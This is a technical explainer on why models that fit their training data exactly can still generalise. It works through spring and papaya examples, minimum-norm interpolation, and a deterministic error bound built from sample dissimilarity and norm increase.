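# Interpolating learners: when models with zero training loss still generalise, and what the sample-dependent error bound explains

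## What it means to fit the training data exactly

Supervised machine learning turns examples, such as past house sales and their prices, into a rule for predicting new cases, such as the price of the next house. An interpolating learner is an algorithm whose rule reproduces every training example without error. Large neural networks often do this or come close, and many of them also predict well on data not used in training. Statisticians had long treated an exact fit as a warning, because measurements contain random errors and a rule that reproduces the measurements also reproduces the errors. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) surveys the mathematics of the subject and locates the difficulty in choosing among exact fits, since a rich class of models contains a great many and only some of them predict new data well.

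### Samples, losses and noise

Suppose a spring is 1 + t decimetres long when a weight of t kilograms hangs from it. A learner has to recover this rule from ruler readings that are each half a decimetre too long or too short, with equal chance. It has two readings, 0.5 with no weight and 2.5 with one kilogram, while the true lengths are 1 and 2.

The two pairs (0, 0.5) and (1, 2.5) form a sample, which in general is a finite set of inputs xᵢ with their labels yᵢ. A model is a function that assigns a prediction to every input, and a learning algorithm is a procedure that takes a sample and returns a model. Loss measures the misfit between the two. For a sample S of n pairs and a model f̂, the average squared loss is

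L(S, f̂) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))².

When S is the sample used for training, this number is the in-sample loss (or training loss). When S is some other sample, it is the out-of-sample loss. An algorithm interpolates its training sample if its output has zero in-sample loss. Raginsky and Recht (2026) give these definitions without using probability in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, so the second sample can be any set of pairs. Most of the theory also assumes that both samples consist of independent draws from the same probability distribution, and studies the expected out-of-sample loss.

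Each label in the spring example has the form yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where f is the unknown true function and εᵢ is label noise, the random part that no predictor can foresee. Every error is plus or minus a half, so the noise variance σ² is 0.25. Even someone who knows the rule 1 + t exactly will miss each new reading by a half, for an expected squared loss of 0.25. No model can do better on average, and this lowest achievable loss is called the Bayes loss. For squared loss, the model that predicts the mean label at every input attains it.

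The true rule also misses both training readings by a half, so its in-sample loss is 0.25. When labels are noisy, an interpolating learner therefore never returns the best model, because its predictions must differ from the true rule's at every training input with nonzero noise.

### Why zero training loss settles nothing

A model can reach zero training loss without learning anything. *Understanding Machine Learning*, a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), gives the example of predicting from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty. Papayas are spread evenly over a square of area 2, and the tasty ones fill a smaller square of area 1 inside it. A lookup table returns the stored label for any papaya that matches one in the training sample, and "not tasty" for every other papaya. Its training error is zero on any sample. Its error on new papayas is one half, no better than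 a coin toss, because a new papaya will almost surely match none in the sample. The table therefore labels it "not tasty", which is wrong for the half of papayas that are tasty.

The labels in this example have no noise, so noise cannot explain the failure. The model's odd form does not explain it either. A polynomial thresholded at zero can represent the same table (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set the proof as an exercise), so an algorithm that searches among polynomials for zero training error may well return it.

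The papaya table predicts badly because of how it answers away from the stored points, and a classifier that also stores every training label can predict well if it answers differently there. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) shows this for classification with noisy labels. Any classifier that fits n such labels exactly must carry information about them equal to at least n times the uncertainty that remains in a label once the input is known, so it has to memorise the noise. One classifier in the paper reproduces the training labels and, at a new input, takes a majority vote among the training points that share a certain feature with it. As the sample grows, the probability that the vote misses the more common label goes to zero.

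### The textbook expectation and the calculation behind it

The usual teaching is that a model should not fit its training data exactly, because it would then also fit the random errors in the sample, and the next sample will have different errors. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman wrote in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009) that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". Belkin quotes this line beside one from a book on non-parametric statistics, which rejected a procedure because it might interpolate the data and so was "not a reasonable estimate".

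Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, traces much of this teaching to how statisticians scored models. They often kept the training inputs fixed and asked how well a model would predict a second set of labels at those inputs. At the training input xᵢ, an interpolating learner predicts yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ. A redrawn label there is f(xᵢ) + εᵢ′, where εᵢ′ is an independent error. The prediction therefore misses by εᵢ′ − εᵢ, whose expected square is σ² + σ² = 2σ². The true function f would have an expected squared error of only σ².

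We can check this by hand in the spring example. The model predicts 0.5 at zero weight, where a new reading is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The squared loss is then either 0 or 1, and averages 0.5, which is twice the noise variance of 0.25. The same holds at one kilogram.

The notebook page *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) derives the same figure from a more general identity. For any learner, the expected loss on redrawn labels exceeds the expected training loss by (2/n) Σ Cov(εᵢ, f̂(xᵢ)), which is twice the average covariance between the noise in a label and the prediction at that input. The covariance would be zero for a learner that ignored the noise. An exact fit reproduces each label, including its noise, so each covariance equals σ². Since the training loss is zero, the expected loss on redrawn labels is 2σ².

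The calculation is the same for every interpolating learner. A lookup table and the most sophisticated neural network that fits the same noisy labels exactly both score 2σ² on this measure, twice the loss of the best model. Their losses can differ only at new inputs. The table below gives the expected squared loss of several models for the spring, with the two training readings held at 0.5 and 2.5.

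| Model | Training loss | Redrawn labels at 0 and 1 kg | New reading at 0.5 kg | New reading at 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule, 1 + t | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lookup table, zero elsewhere | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 9.25 |
| 0.5 + 2t | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 + t + t² | 0 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 + 2t² | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30.5 |

The four exact fits agree in the first two columns of numbers and disagree widely in the last two. At half a kilogram, the straight line happens to pass through the true length, so it has the lowest achievable loss even though it also fits the noise. At two kilograms, every exact fit does badly, and the lookup table, which predicts a length of zero, does better than both curved fits.

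An exact fit can have lower error at new inputs than at the training inputs, as the straight line illustrates, but it can also have higher error. At a training input, an interpolating learner makes no systematic error, only the error caused by noise. At other inputs, its predictions may also be systematically wrong. Curth simulated this with 100 training points, five features and a smooth but nonlinear true function. When the labels contained no noise, a rule that copied the label of the nearest training point had no error at the training inputs, but it had higher error at new inputs than rules that averaged several neighbours.

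The favourable cases depend on a model that behaves differently near its training points and away from them. Curth cites random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Forests that fit exactly act as if they copied a single label on their training inputs and averaged several labels on other inputs. Wyner and colleagues had earlier called such models "spiked-smooth". The spikes do harm only where training inputs come up again, which sometimes happens in practice. For example, when a survey records age in broad bands, many people share one input, and the 2σ² result applies to them in full.

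Curth also objects to the phrase "benign overfitting", which researchers use for exact fits to noisy data that still predict well. Under the older definition, a model is overfit only if its predictions suffer, so overfitting could never be benign. Although the phrase has stuck, interpolation, which means fitting the training data exactly, should be distinguished from overfitting, which means predicting poorly on other data.

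### Norms, measurements and kernels

To choose among exact fits, we need a way to rank them, most commonly by size. A norm assigns a size to every function in a space. For the spring, let the space contain all functions b₀ + b₁t + b₂t², and let the norm be the length of the coefficient vector, the square root of b₀² + b₁² + b₂². This norm comes from an inner product, which multiplies the matching coefficients of two functions and adds the products. The inner product of a function with itself is its squared norm, and two functions are orthogonal, or perpendicular, when their inner product is zero.

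A linear measurement u takes a function and returns a number. The measurement of a sum is the sum of the measurements, and doubling the function doubles the number. The standard example is the value of a function at a point, but its slope at a point and its average over an interval are also linear measurements. Raginsky and Recht write samples as pairs (u, y) of a measurement and its result, which covers all of these cases. In the spring example, the value at weight t is the inner product of (b₀, b₁, b₂) with the vector (1, t, t²). The norm of a measurement is the largest value it can take on a function of norm 1. For the value at t = 0 the norm is 1, at t = 1 it is √3, and at t = 2 it is √21, about 4.6. A modest change in the coefficients can therefore make a large difference at two kilograms, as in the last column of the table.

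A kernel K(s, t) is the inner product of the measurements at s and t, and it gives a similarity score for the two inputs. For the spring, K(s, t) = 1 + st + s²t². One can also start by choosing a positive definite similarity function, which then defines the function space, its norm and its inner product. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖²/2), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards zero as they move apart. Its function space has infinitely many dimensions, but computations need only the kernel values between pairs of points. As Belkin notes, exactly one weighted sum of kernels centred on the training points, Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x), reproduces all the labels.

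### The minimum-norm interpolator

The minimum-norm interpolator is the exact fit with the smallest norm in the chosen space. For linear regression it has a closed formula. Put the n training inputs, each a vector of p features, into the rows of a matrix X, and the labels into a vector y. A coefficient vector b is an exact fit when Xb = y. If there are more features than examples and the rows are linearly independent, infinitely many vectors satisfy this, and the smallest is

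b̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Multiplying b̂ by X gives y, so b̂ is an exact fit. To see that it is the shortest one, take any other exact fit b and let d = b − b̂. Since Xb = Xb̂ = y, we have Xd = 0, so d is orthogonal to every row of X. But b̂ is a weighted sum of those rows, so d is also orthogonal to b̂, and by Pythagoras ‖b‖² = ‖b̂‖² + ‖d‖². Since d is not zero, b is longer than b̂.

For the spring, the rows of X are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The matrix XXᵀ holds the kernel values K(0, 0) = 1, K(0, 1) = 1 and K(1, 1) = 3, and the formula gives the first row weight −0.5 and the second row weight 1. So b̂ = (0.5, 1, 1), which is the curve 0.5 + t + t² in the fourth row of the table. Its squared norm is 2.25. Every other exact fit in the space has the form (0.5, 1 + c, 1 − c) and squared norm 2.25 + 2c², and c = 1 gives the straight line.

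The minimum-norm interpolator matters in practice because an ordinary training method finds it unasked. Gradient descent improves a model by small steps, each in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. For linear regression the step is

b ← b + ηXᵀ(y − Xb),

where η is the step size. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give a short proof that these steps, if they begin at b = 0 and η is small enough, converge to b̂. Each step adds to b a weighted sum of the rows of X, so b never leaves the set of such sums. A small enough η guarantees convergence to a vector that minimises the training loss, here an exact fit, and b̂ is the only exact fit in that set.

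In the spring example, both rows have equal second and third entries, so gradient descent started from zero can only produce vectors of that kind. With η = 0.25, the first step leads to (0.75, 0.625, 0.625), and the limit is the minimum-norm solution (0.5, 1, 1), the only exact fit with equal second and third entries. If gradient descent instead starts from (0, 1, −1), which is orthogonal to both rows, the steps leave that initial part unchanged, and the limit is (0.5, 2, 0), the straight line. The training loss is zero at both end points, so it doesn't determine which one gradient descent reaches. The minimum-norm solution is also the limit, as the penalty shrinks to zero, of ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared norm to the training loss.

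A small norm does not guarantee good prediction. On these two readings the straight line has nearly twice the squared norm of b̂ but predicts better at both new weights, because the true rule has no t² term and minimising the norm does not favour functions without one. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) takes it as well established that the choice of exact fit can greatly change prediction, and minimum-norm fits are natural to study largely because simple training methods often converge to them. In the regression problems of *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026), with the norm used here, a model that allows some training error predicts better than the exact fit whenever the labels contain noise, but has no advantage when they do not.

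It is therefore one question how large an interpolating learner's out-of-sample loss is, and another whether a given bound predicts that loss. A bound of 1,000 on a loss of 0.3 is true but does not explain why the loss is small. Raginsky and Recht bound out-of-sample loss by the in-sample loss plus a term for the dissimilarity between the training sample and the new one. An exact fit has zero in-sample loss, so the bound equals the second term. For minimum-norm interpolators, that term depends on the distance between the new measurements and the old ones, and on how much the norm would have to grow to fit both samples exactly.

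## The sample-dependent error bound

Suppose a learner has fitted n training measurements exactly, and m new labelled measurements arrive. Raginsky and Recht bound the average squared loss on the new measurements by multiplying a measure of the distance between the samples by the growth in norm. The result involves no probability and comes from numerical approximation, the study of how to estimate a function from a few of its values. Golomb and Weinberger published a version in 1959, and Sard returned to it in papers of 1967 and 1973.

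### Statement and proof

Let S be the training sample, with pairs (uᵢ, yᵢ), and S′ the new sample, with pairs (u′ⱼ, y′ⱼ). Let ⟨u, f⟩ be the value of the measurement u on the function f. Let f̂ be the minimum-norm interpolator of S, and f̂₊ the minimum-norm interpolator of S and S′ together. We assume both exist.

The dissimilarity D describes how much freedom the training measurements leave in the new ones. Consider a function h that is zero on every training measurement. Adding h to an exact fit produces another exact fit, so the training labels put no limit on how much of h the unknown function contains. If h can be large on the new measurements, a learner may go badly wrong there. D is the largest root-mean-square value that such a function can reach on the new measurements when its norm is 1:

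D² = max { (1/m) Σⱼ ⟨u′ⱼ, h⟩² : ‖h‖ = 1 and ⟨uᵢ, h⟩ = 0 for every i }.

If every new measurement repeats an old one, D is zero. The sample-dependent error bound, in its general form, is

L(S′, f̂) ≤ D² ‖f̂₊ − f̂‖².

To prove it, let d = f̂₊ − f̂. Both functions reproduce the training labels, so ⟨uᵢ, d⟩ = 0 for every training measurement. Also, f̂₊ reproduces the new labels, so the error of f̂ on the new measurement u′ⱼ is

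y′ⱼ − ⟨u′ⱼ, f̂⟩ = ⟨u′ⱼ, f̂₊⟩ − ⟨u′ⱼ, f̂⟩ = ⟨u′ⱼ, d⟩.

The loss is therefore (1/m) Σ ⟨u′ⱼ, d⟩². If d is zero, so is the loss. Otherwise d/‖d‖ has norm 1 and is zero on the training measurements, so it is one of the functions in the definition of D. Its mean square on the new measurements is at most D², so the loss is at most ‖d‖²D².

The argument so far applies to any interpolating learner. If f is some other exact fit to the training data, the same steps give L(S′, f) ≤ D² ‖f̂₊ − f‖². The minimum norm matters only in the next step, which also needs a Hilbert space, a complete space whose norm comes from an inner product. There d is orthogonal to f̂, as in the linear regression of the introduction, so ‖f̂₊‖² = ‖f̂‖² + ‖d‖², and the bound becomes

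L(S′, f̂) ≤ D² (‖f̂₊‖² − ‖f̂‖²).

The difference in brackets is the norm increase.

For other norms the second form can fail. Let the norm of a pair (b₁, b₂) be |b₁| + |b₂|, and take one training measurement (1, 0.9) with label 1. The smallest exact fit is (1, 0). Adding a new measurement (0, 1) with label 1 forces the fit (0.1, 1), whose squared norm is 1.21. The squared norm rises by only 0.21, although the two fits are 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 apart. Here D is 1/1.9, so the general form gives a bound of 1, which equals the actual loss. The second form would give 0.06, which is less than the actual loss and so not a valid bound.

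### Which factor depends on the labels

In this example, measurements are points in the plane and the norm is the usual length. The training sample has one measurement, (1, 0), with label 1, so f̂ = (1, 0). The new measurement is (0.96, 0.28), which also has length 1 and points about 16 degrees away from the training measurement. Only multiples of (0, 1) are zero on the training measurement, and (0, 1) takes the value 0.28 on the new one, so D² = 0.28² = 0.0784.

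The learner predicts 0.96. If the new label is 1.24, the prediction is off by 0.28 and the loss is 0.0784. The only function that fits both labels is (1, 1), with squared norm 2, so the squared norm increases by 1 and the bound is also 0.0784. If the new label is 2, the prediction is off by 1.04 and the loss is 1.08. Fitting both labels then requires a second coordinate of 1.04/0.28, or about 3.7, which increases the squared norm by 13.8. The increase is large because the two measurements are nearly parallel but their labels are 1 and 2.

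D was the same in both cases because its definition contains no labels. Computing it requires only the training inputs and the new inputs. The norm increase also depends on the new labels, so the full bound can be computed only for a test sample that is already labelled.

The spring example from the introduction shows how the two factors trade off. Its minimum-norm fit was 0.5 + t + t². The functions that are zero at both training weights, 0 and 1 kg, are the multiples of t − t², so D² at a new weight t is (t − t²)²/2. The table shows the two possible readings at each new weight.

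| New weight | D² | New reading | Norm increase | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg | 0.031 | 1 | 2 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 kg | 0.031 | 2 | 18 | 0.5625 |
| 2 kg | 2 | 2.5 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 kg | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

The average norm increase is larger at half a kilogram (10) than at two kilograms (6.25), but the average loss at half a kilogram is 40 times smaller because D² is 64 times smaller. In this case, the prediction at half a kilogram is good because the new weight lies between the two old ones, not because the learner has found a function that needs little change.

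### Computing the dissimilarity

For a single new measurement u′ in a Hilbert space, D is the distance from u′ to the span of the training measurements, the set of all their weighted sums. We can write u′ as p + q, where p is in the span and q is orthogonal to it. Any h that is zero on the training measurements has ⟨u′, h⟩ = ⟨q, h⟩. Among such h of norm 1, this is largest for h = q/‖q‖, where it equals ‖q‖, the distance from u′ to the span. In the example above, q is (0, 0.28).

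With several new measurements we do the same for each and obtain leftover parts q₁, …, qₘ. D² is then the largest mean of ⟨qⱼ, h⟩² over functions h of norm 1. This is an eigenvalue problem: D² equals the largest eigenvalue of the m × m matrix of inner products ⟨qᵢ, qⱼ⟩, divided by m. When the measurements are values of a function in a space with kernel K, we can compute that matrix from kernel values alone. Let A hold the kernel values between pairs of training inputs, C those between new and training inputs, and E those between pairs of new inputs. Then

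D² = λ_max(E − C A⁻¹ Cᵀ) / m,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. The matrix subtracted from E is the part of the new measurements that the training measurements account for.

Raginsky and Recht reach the same quantity through a larger eigenvalue problem, but their printed recipe contains a slip. They maximise over coefficient vectors ξ subject to a linear constraint Tξ = 0 for the training measurements, then change variables with the square root of the full kernel matrix K. The constraint should then become TK^(−1/2)η = 0, but they keep the old one. On the example in the plane, the printed recipe gives 0.026 instead of 0.0784. This can't be right, because with label 1.24 and a norm increase of 1 the loss is 0.0784, which exceeds the resulting bound of 0.026.

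The bound can exceed the loss when there are several new measurements, because D² depends only on the worst direction. Let the training measurement be (1, 0, 0) and the new ones (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5), both with label 1. The minimum-norm fit predicts 0 for both, so the loss is 1. The leftover parts are the new measurements themselves, with squared lengths 1 and 0.25, so D² = 1/2. To fit the new labels, the fit's second coordinate must become 1 and its third must become 2, which increases the squared norm by 1 + 4 = 5. The bound is therefore 5 × 1/2 = 2.5. It exceeds the loss because D² is set by the second coordinate, while most of the norm increase is in the third, where the measurement is weak.

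The gap grows as the new measurements become more unequal. Suppose 100 new measurements are orthogonal to one another and to the training data. One has length 1, the other 99 have length 0.1, and every label is 1. The loss is still 1, but D² is 0.01 and the norm increase is 1 + 99 × 100 = 9,901, so the bound is about 99. The remedy is to add the new measurements one at a time, each to the training sample alone, and average the 100 separate products. This gives exactly 1 in the example, but it requires a separate norm calculation for every new measurement.

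D also has an upper limit that is easy to compute. If every new measurement has norm at most R, then ⟨u′ⱼ, h⟩² ≤ R² for every h of norm 1, so D ≤ R. When the measurements are values of a function in a kernel space, R² is the largest K(x, x) among the new inputs, which is 1 for the Gaussian kernel. Replacing D with R discards all information about how close the samples are. In the example in the plane, R² is 1, nearly thirteen times D².

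### One new measurement

The loss equalled the bound in every example with one new measurement in a Hilbert space. Liang and Recht (2021), in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes*, prove that this always happens:

(y′ − ⟨u′, f̂⟩)² = D² (‖f̂₊‖² − ‖f̂‖²).

They give an algebraic proof, which uses the formula for inverting a matrix in blocks, and a geometric one. The geometric proof starts from the fact that f̂₊ is a weighted sum of the training measurements and u′. The correction d = f̂₊ − f̂ is also such a sum, and it is orthogonal to the training measurements, so it must be a multiple of the leftover part q. The correction has to raise the prediction on u′ by the error e = y′ − ⟨u′, f̂⟩. Since ⟨u′, q⟩ = ‖q‖² = D², the multiple is e/D². The squared norm of d is then (e/D²)² × D² = e²/D². This is the increase in squared norm, and multiplying it by D² gives e².

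The proof also gives a way to train on one example at a time. For each new example, the learner predicts the label, records the error, and moves the function along q just far enough to remove it. The function still fits every earlier label because q is orthogonal to every earlier measurement.

For a single point, the equality is a weak explanation of out-of-sample loss, even though it is exact. The last line of the proof shows that the norm increase is the squared error divided by D². For a fixed D, then, saying that a prediction was good because the norm increase was small is the same as saying that it was good because its error was small. Once we know the label, we can compute the error directly. The equality becomes informative only if we have a separate reason to expect a small norm increase.

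With label noise of variance σ², the expected loss on a fresh label is at least σ², so the expected norm increase is at least σ²/D². For the spring at half a kilogram, with σ² = 0.25 and D² = 1/32, this minimum is 8, so noise accounts for 8 of the average increase of 10. The closer a new noisy measurement lies to the old ones, the larger the norm increase. If the new input repeats an old one with a different label, D is zero, but no function fits both labels, so f̂₊ does not exist and the bound does not apply. This is the case for the redrawn labels in the introduction, on which every exact fit has expected loss 2σ².

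What we need before the label arrives is a limit on the norm of the unknown function. Suppose some function of norm at most r produces both the old labels and the new one. It fits all the data, so ‖f̂₊‖ ≤ r, and the equality gives

(y′ − ⟨u′, f̂⟩)² ≤ D² (r² − ‖f̂‖²).

Mathematicians call this bound the hypercircle inequality. *Asymptotic Properties of Minimum Norm and Optimal Quadratures* credits its first appearance to Synge, before Golomb and Weinberger. Valentin (1968), in *The Use of the Hypercircle Inequality*, applied it to values of functions of a complex variable. The quantity being estimated can be any linear measurement of the function. Valentin's main example estimated an integral from five values of the function, with a guaranteed limit on the error.

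In the plane, with r² = 2, the inequality places the new label between 0.68 and 1.24. Both ends are possible, since (1, −1) and (1, 1) have squared norm 2 and fit the training label. With r² = 14.8, the range is about −0.08 to 2. The minimum-norm prediction is the midpoint of the range for every r, so a learner can make it without knowing r. *Learning from Non-Random Data in Hilbert Spaces* (Foucart, Liao and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general result for optimal recovery, a theory from the 1970s and 1980s that looks for the method with the smallest worst-case error. When we know only the unknown function's measurements and a limit on its norm, the optimal method reduces to minimum-norm interpolation. The method does not depend on the limit, which affects only how large the error can be.

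### How badly another exact fit can do

Raginsky and Recht also show that no general argument can improve on D² for several new measurements. Take any r at least as large as ‖f̂‖, and any small positive ε. Then there is an exact fit f̃ to the training data, with norm at most r, whose loss on the new sample satisfies

L(S′, f̃) ≥ D² ‖f̃ − f̂‖² − ε.

To prove it, let c² = r² − ‖f̂‖². If c is zero, f̃ = f̂ works. Otherwise, let h be a function of norm 1 that is zero on the training measurements and has mean square at least D² − ε/c² on the new ones. The two candidates, f̂ + ch and f̂ − ch, both fit the training data. Since h is orthogonal to f̂, each has squared norm ‖f̂‖² + c² = r², as required.

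Let eⱼ be the error of f̂ on the new measurement u′ⱼ, and let vⱼ = ⟨u′ⱼ, h⟩. The losses of the two candidates are

(1/m) Σ (eⱼ ∓ c vⱼ)² = (1/m) Σ eⱼ² ∓ (2c/m) Σ eⱼvⱼ + (c²/m) Σ vⱼ².

The middle term has opposite signs for the two candidates, so it is nonnegative for at least one of them. That candidate's loss is at least the loss of f̂ plus c²D² − ε, where c² = ‖f̃ − f̂‖². This proves slightly more than the theorem claims, because the bound also includes the loss of f̂.

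The printed proof adds ch to f̂₊, the fit to both samples, instead of to f̂. The resulting function may exceed the norm limit. In a two-dimensional example with new label 1.24 and r² = 2, f̂₊ = (1, 1), c = 1 and h = (0, 1), so the sum is (1, 2), whose squared norm of 5 is above the limit of 2. The corrected proof compares (1, 1), which predicts the new label exactly, with (1, −1), which predicts 0.68 and has loss 0.3136, four times D².

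On the same data, with the same limit on the norm, one exact fit may therefore be perfect on the new sample and another as bad as the bound allows. A learning algorithm that can return any exact fit of norm r might return the bad one even if nobody searches for it, and we can rule that out only by knowing more about the algorithm.

### Averaging over sample sizes

The norm increase is hard to predict for one step, but the increases over many steps have a simple sum. Let the pairs arrive in some order, and let f̂ₖ be the minimum-norm fit to the first k of them, with f̂₀ = 0. If every measurement has norm at most R, the squared error of f̂ₖ on the next pair is at most R²(‖f̂ₖ₊₁‖² − ‖f̂ₖ‖²). When we add these inequalities from k = 0 to n − 1, each intermediate norm appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. What remains is

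Σ (errors on the next pair)² ≤ R² ‖f̂ₙ‖².

Liang and Recht derive the bound for an arbitrary sequence of labels. Earlier results of this kind needed stronger assumptions. Bernstein bounded the running error when a linear model had produced the labels without noise, and Klasner and Simon extended the approach to noisy labels. For classification with labels +1 and −1, a prediction with the wrong sign has a squared error of at least 1, so the bound also limits the number of mistakes. If R is 1 and the final fit to 10,000 examples has squared norm 500, the learner made at most 500 mistakes as it went through them.

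Independent sampling now turns a statement about the running error into one about new data. Suppose all pairs are independent draws from one distribution. A new pair together with k training pairs makes k + 1 independent draws, so the expected squared norm of the fit to all of them is that of f̂ₖ₊₁. Taking expectations gives

E[loss of f̂ₖ on a new pair] ≤ R² (E‖f̂ₖ₊₁‖² − E‖f̂ₖ‖²).

The same holds for a new sample of any size, because its expected average loss equals the expected loss on a single pair. Add the inequalities from k = 1 to n, let the intermediate terms cancel, drop −E‖f̂₁‖², and divide by n:

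average over k = 1, …, n of E[loss of f̂ₖ] ≤ R² E‖f̂ₙ₊₁‖² / n.

If one function of norm B fits every pair that the distribution can produce, it also fits the first n + 1 pairs, so f̂ₙ₊₁ has norm at most B. The right-hand side of the averaged form of the bound is then at most R²B²/n. With R = 1 and B = 10, the average expected loss over the first 10,000 sample sizes is at most 0.01.

The averaged form bounds the loss over all the sample sizes together, not at any particular one, so Raginsky and Recht state their conclusion for the best size up to n. Even without noise, adding a data point can make a prediction worse. Suppose the true function is (1, 1) and the new measurement is (1, −1), whose label is 0. With no data, the minimum-norm function is zero and correctly predicts 0. After one training measurement (1, 0) with label 1, the fit is (1, 0), which predicts 1. D² falls from 2 to 1, and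 adding training data to a sample can never raise it, but the norm increase goes from 0 to 1.

Liang and Recht offer two ways around this. If we know that the expected loss never rises with the sample size, the expected loss at size n is at most the average over sizes up to n. Otherwise, the learner can average f̂₁, …, f̂ₙ and predict with the averaged function. Squared loss is convex, so the loss of the averaged function is at most the average of the losses. Computing the averaged function takes only n more arithmetic operations than computing the final fit.

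With noisy labels there is no fixed B. Each expected error on the next pair is at least σ², so n of them sum to at least nσ². The expected squared norm of f̂ₙ must therefore be at least nσ²/R², which means it grows at least in proportion to the sample size. The averaged form never falls below σ², which is correct because the loss doesn't either. But the form gives a useful figure for noisy data only if the squared norm grows little faster than this minimum. Liang and Recht warn that norms may grow rapidly in regression, and leave open the conditions for slower growth.

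### Which assumptions can we check?

Most theories of generalisation start with the assumption that ended the last derivation, that the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Raginsky and Recht object that such assumptions "cannot be verified even in principle", because we see one training sample and never the distribution. They also complain that people rely on the assumption too much to explain results after the fact. People say the new data were out of distribution when a model fails, and that the model adapted to a new domain when it succeeds on unfamiliar data, without measuring anything to support either explanation. Raginsky and Recht propose proving the deterministic bound first and adding a probability model at the end, if at all, to show when D and the norm increase will be small. They apply the same approach to maximum-margin classifiers and to some non-convex training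 problems.

*Which distribution were you sampled from?* (2024) goes further and argues that true data-generating distributions do not exist, and that assuming one is especially problematic in social settings. It accepts that a distribution can be a useful idealisation where conditions are very stable, as with gambling devices or pseudo-random number generators. The argument is convincing for models of house prices or loan defaults, because next year's borrowers are not random draws from a fixed population.

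The deterministic bound also relies on an unverifiable assumption once we use it to predict. By itself it assumes little. With the Gaussian kernel, any labels on finitely many distinct inputs can be fitted exactly, so f̂ and f̂₊ exist. But we need the new labels to compute the bound, and to predict anything before they arrive, we have to assume that a function of limited norm fits both the past and future data. Foucart and colleagues make no probability assumption, but they state that measurements alone reveal nothing meaningful about the unknown function until we restrict what it may be. Raginsky and Recht agree that any claim about new data needs some assumption about how they relate to the old.

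Guaranteed error limits for kernel methods rely on a norm assumption that is hard to verify in practice. *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise* (2020) assumes an upper limit Γ on the norm of the true function and leaves the ways of finding one outside its scope. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) replaces random noise with a second unknown function, which has its own norm limit, and lists the need to know the right limit as a common weakness of such methods. Users typically estimate the limit from the data, but finite data can only give a lower limit, because the minimum-norm interpolator has the smallest norm of any function that fits the data. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) addresses this problem and notes that the usual heuristics for an upper limit invalidate all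 safety guarantees.

So the two assumptions differ less in verifiability than Raginsky and Recht suggest. Data can refute a norm limit, since if f̂ has norm 12, no function of norm 10 fits the sample. Data can also make independent sampling look implausible, for instance when labels drift steadily upwards, but can seldom rule it out. A finite sample cannot confirm either assumption. The probabilistic analysis also relies on the norm, since the rate R²B²/n assumes both independent draws and a function of norm B that fits everything.

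Separating the assumption about fit from the assumption about sampling shows what each contributes. Suppose only that a function of norm B fits the whole sequence, and that an adversary chooses the measurements and their order. The sum of squared errors is still at most R²B². With R = 1 and B² = 100, the learner can make at most 100 errors of size 1 or more, even over a million predictions. But the adversary can choose when the errors come. After a long run of accurate predictions, the next measurement may be orthogonal to all the earlier ones, and then D is as large as the measurement's norm. Independent sampling rules out this choice because every order of the same draws is equally likely, so the average error on past predictions is evidence about the next one.

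## Smooth functions measured without noise

The sample-dependent error bound gives its strongest guarantees when the labels contain no noise and the unknown function varies smoothly, because we can then limit both factors before a new label arrives. Suppose a cart starts at position 0 and moves along a track for one second, and a sensor records its exact position at certain moments. The unknown function f gives the position at each time t from 0 to 1, so f(0) = 0. We measure its size by its slope, which here is the cart's speed:

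‖f‖² = ∫₀¹ f′(t)² dt.

A function with norm 1 may be steep for a short time if it is nearly flat for the rest.

The position at time s is the integral of the slope up to s, so it equals the inner product of f with the kernel K(s, t) = min(s, t). As a function of t, the kernel climbs with slope 1 until t = s and then stays level. A reading at time s has squared norm K(s, s) = s, so no reading has norm above 1.

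### Straight lines and the error between them

All exact fits change by the same amount between neighbouring readings at times a and b, so they have the same average slope there. The average squared slope is at least the square of the average slope, with equality only if the slope is constant. The minimum-norm interpolator therefore joins the readings with straight lines, starting at (0, 0), and stays level after the last reading.

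To find the dissimilarity D at a time x between a and b, we need the largest value at x of a norm-1 function that is zero at every reading. The cheapest way to reach a height v at x is a tent, which climbs in a straight line from a to x and descends in a straight line to b. Its squared norm is v²/(x − a) + v²/(b − x). Setting this to 1 and solving for v² gives

D² = (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a).

D² is largest halfway between two readings, where it equals a quarter of the gap between them. After the last reading, no later reading brings D² back to zero, so it equals the time elapsed since that reading.

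With 100 readings at 0.01, 0.02, …, 1, every gap is 0.01, so D² is at most 0.0025. If f has norm at most 1, the straight-line fit is never off by more than 0.05. The error reaches 0.05 only if f has slope 10 for the first half of one gap, slope −10 for the second half, and slope 0 everywhere else, or the same shape with the signs reversed. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 that returns to zero at every reading also has norm 1, but its error never exceeds 0.005. If f(t) = t, the fit to the readings has norm 1, and the error is zero.

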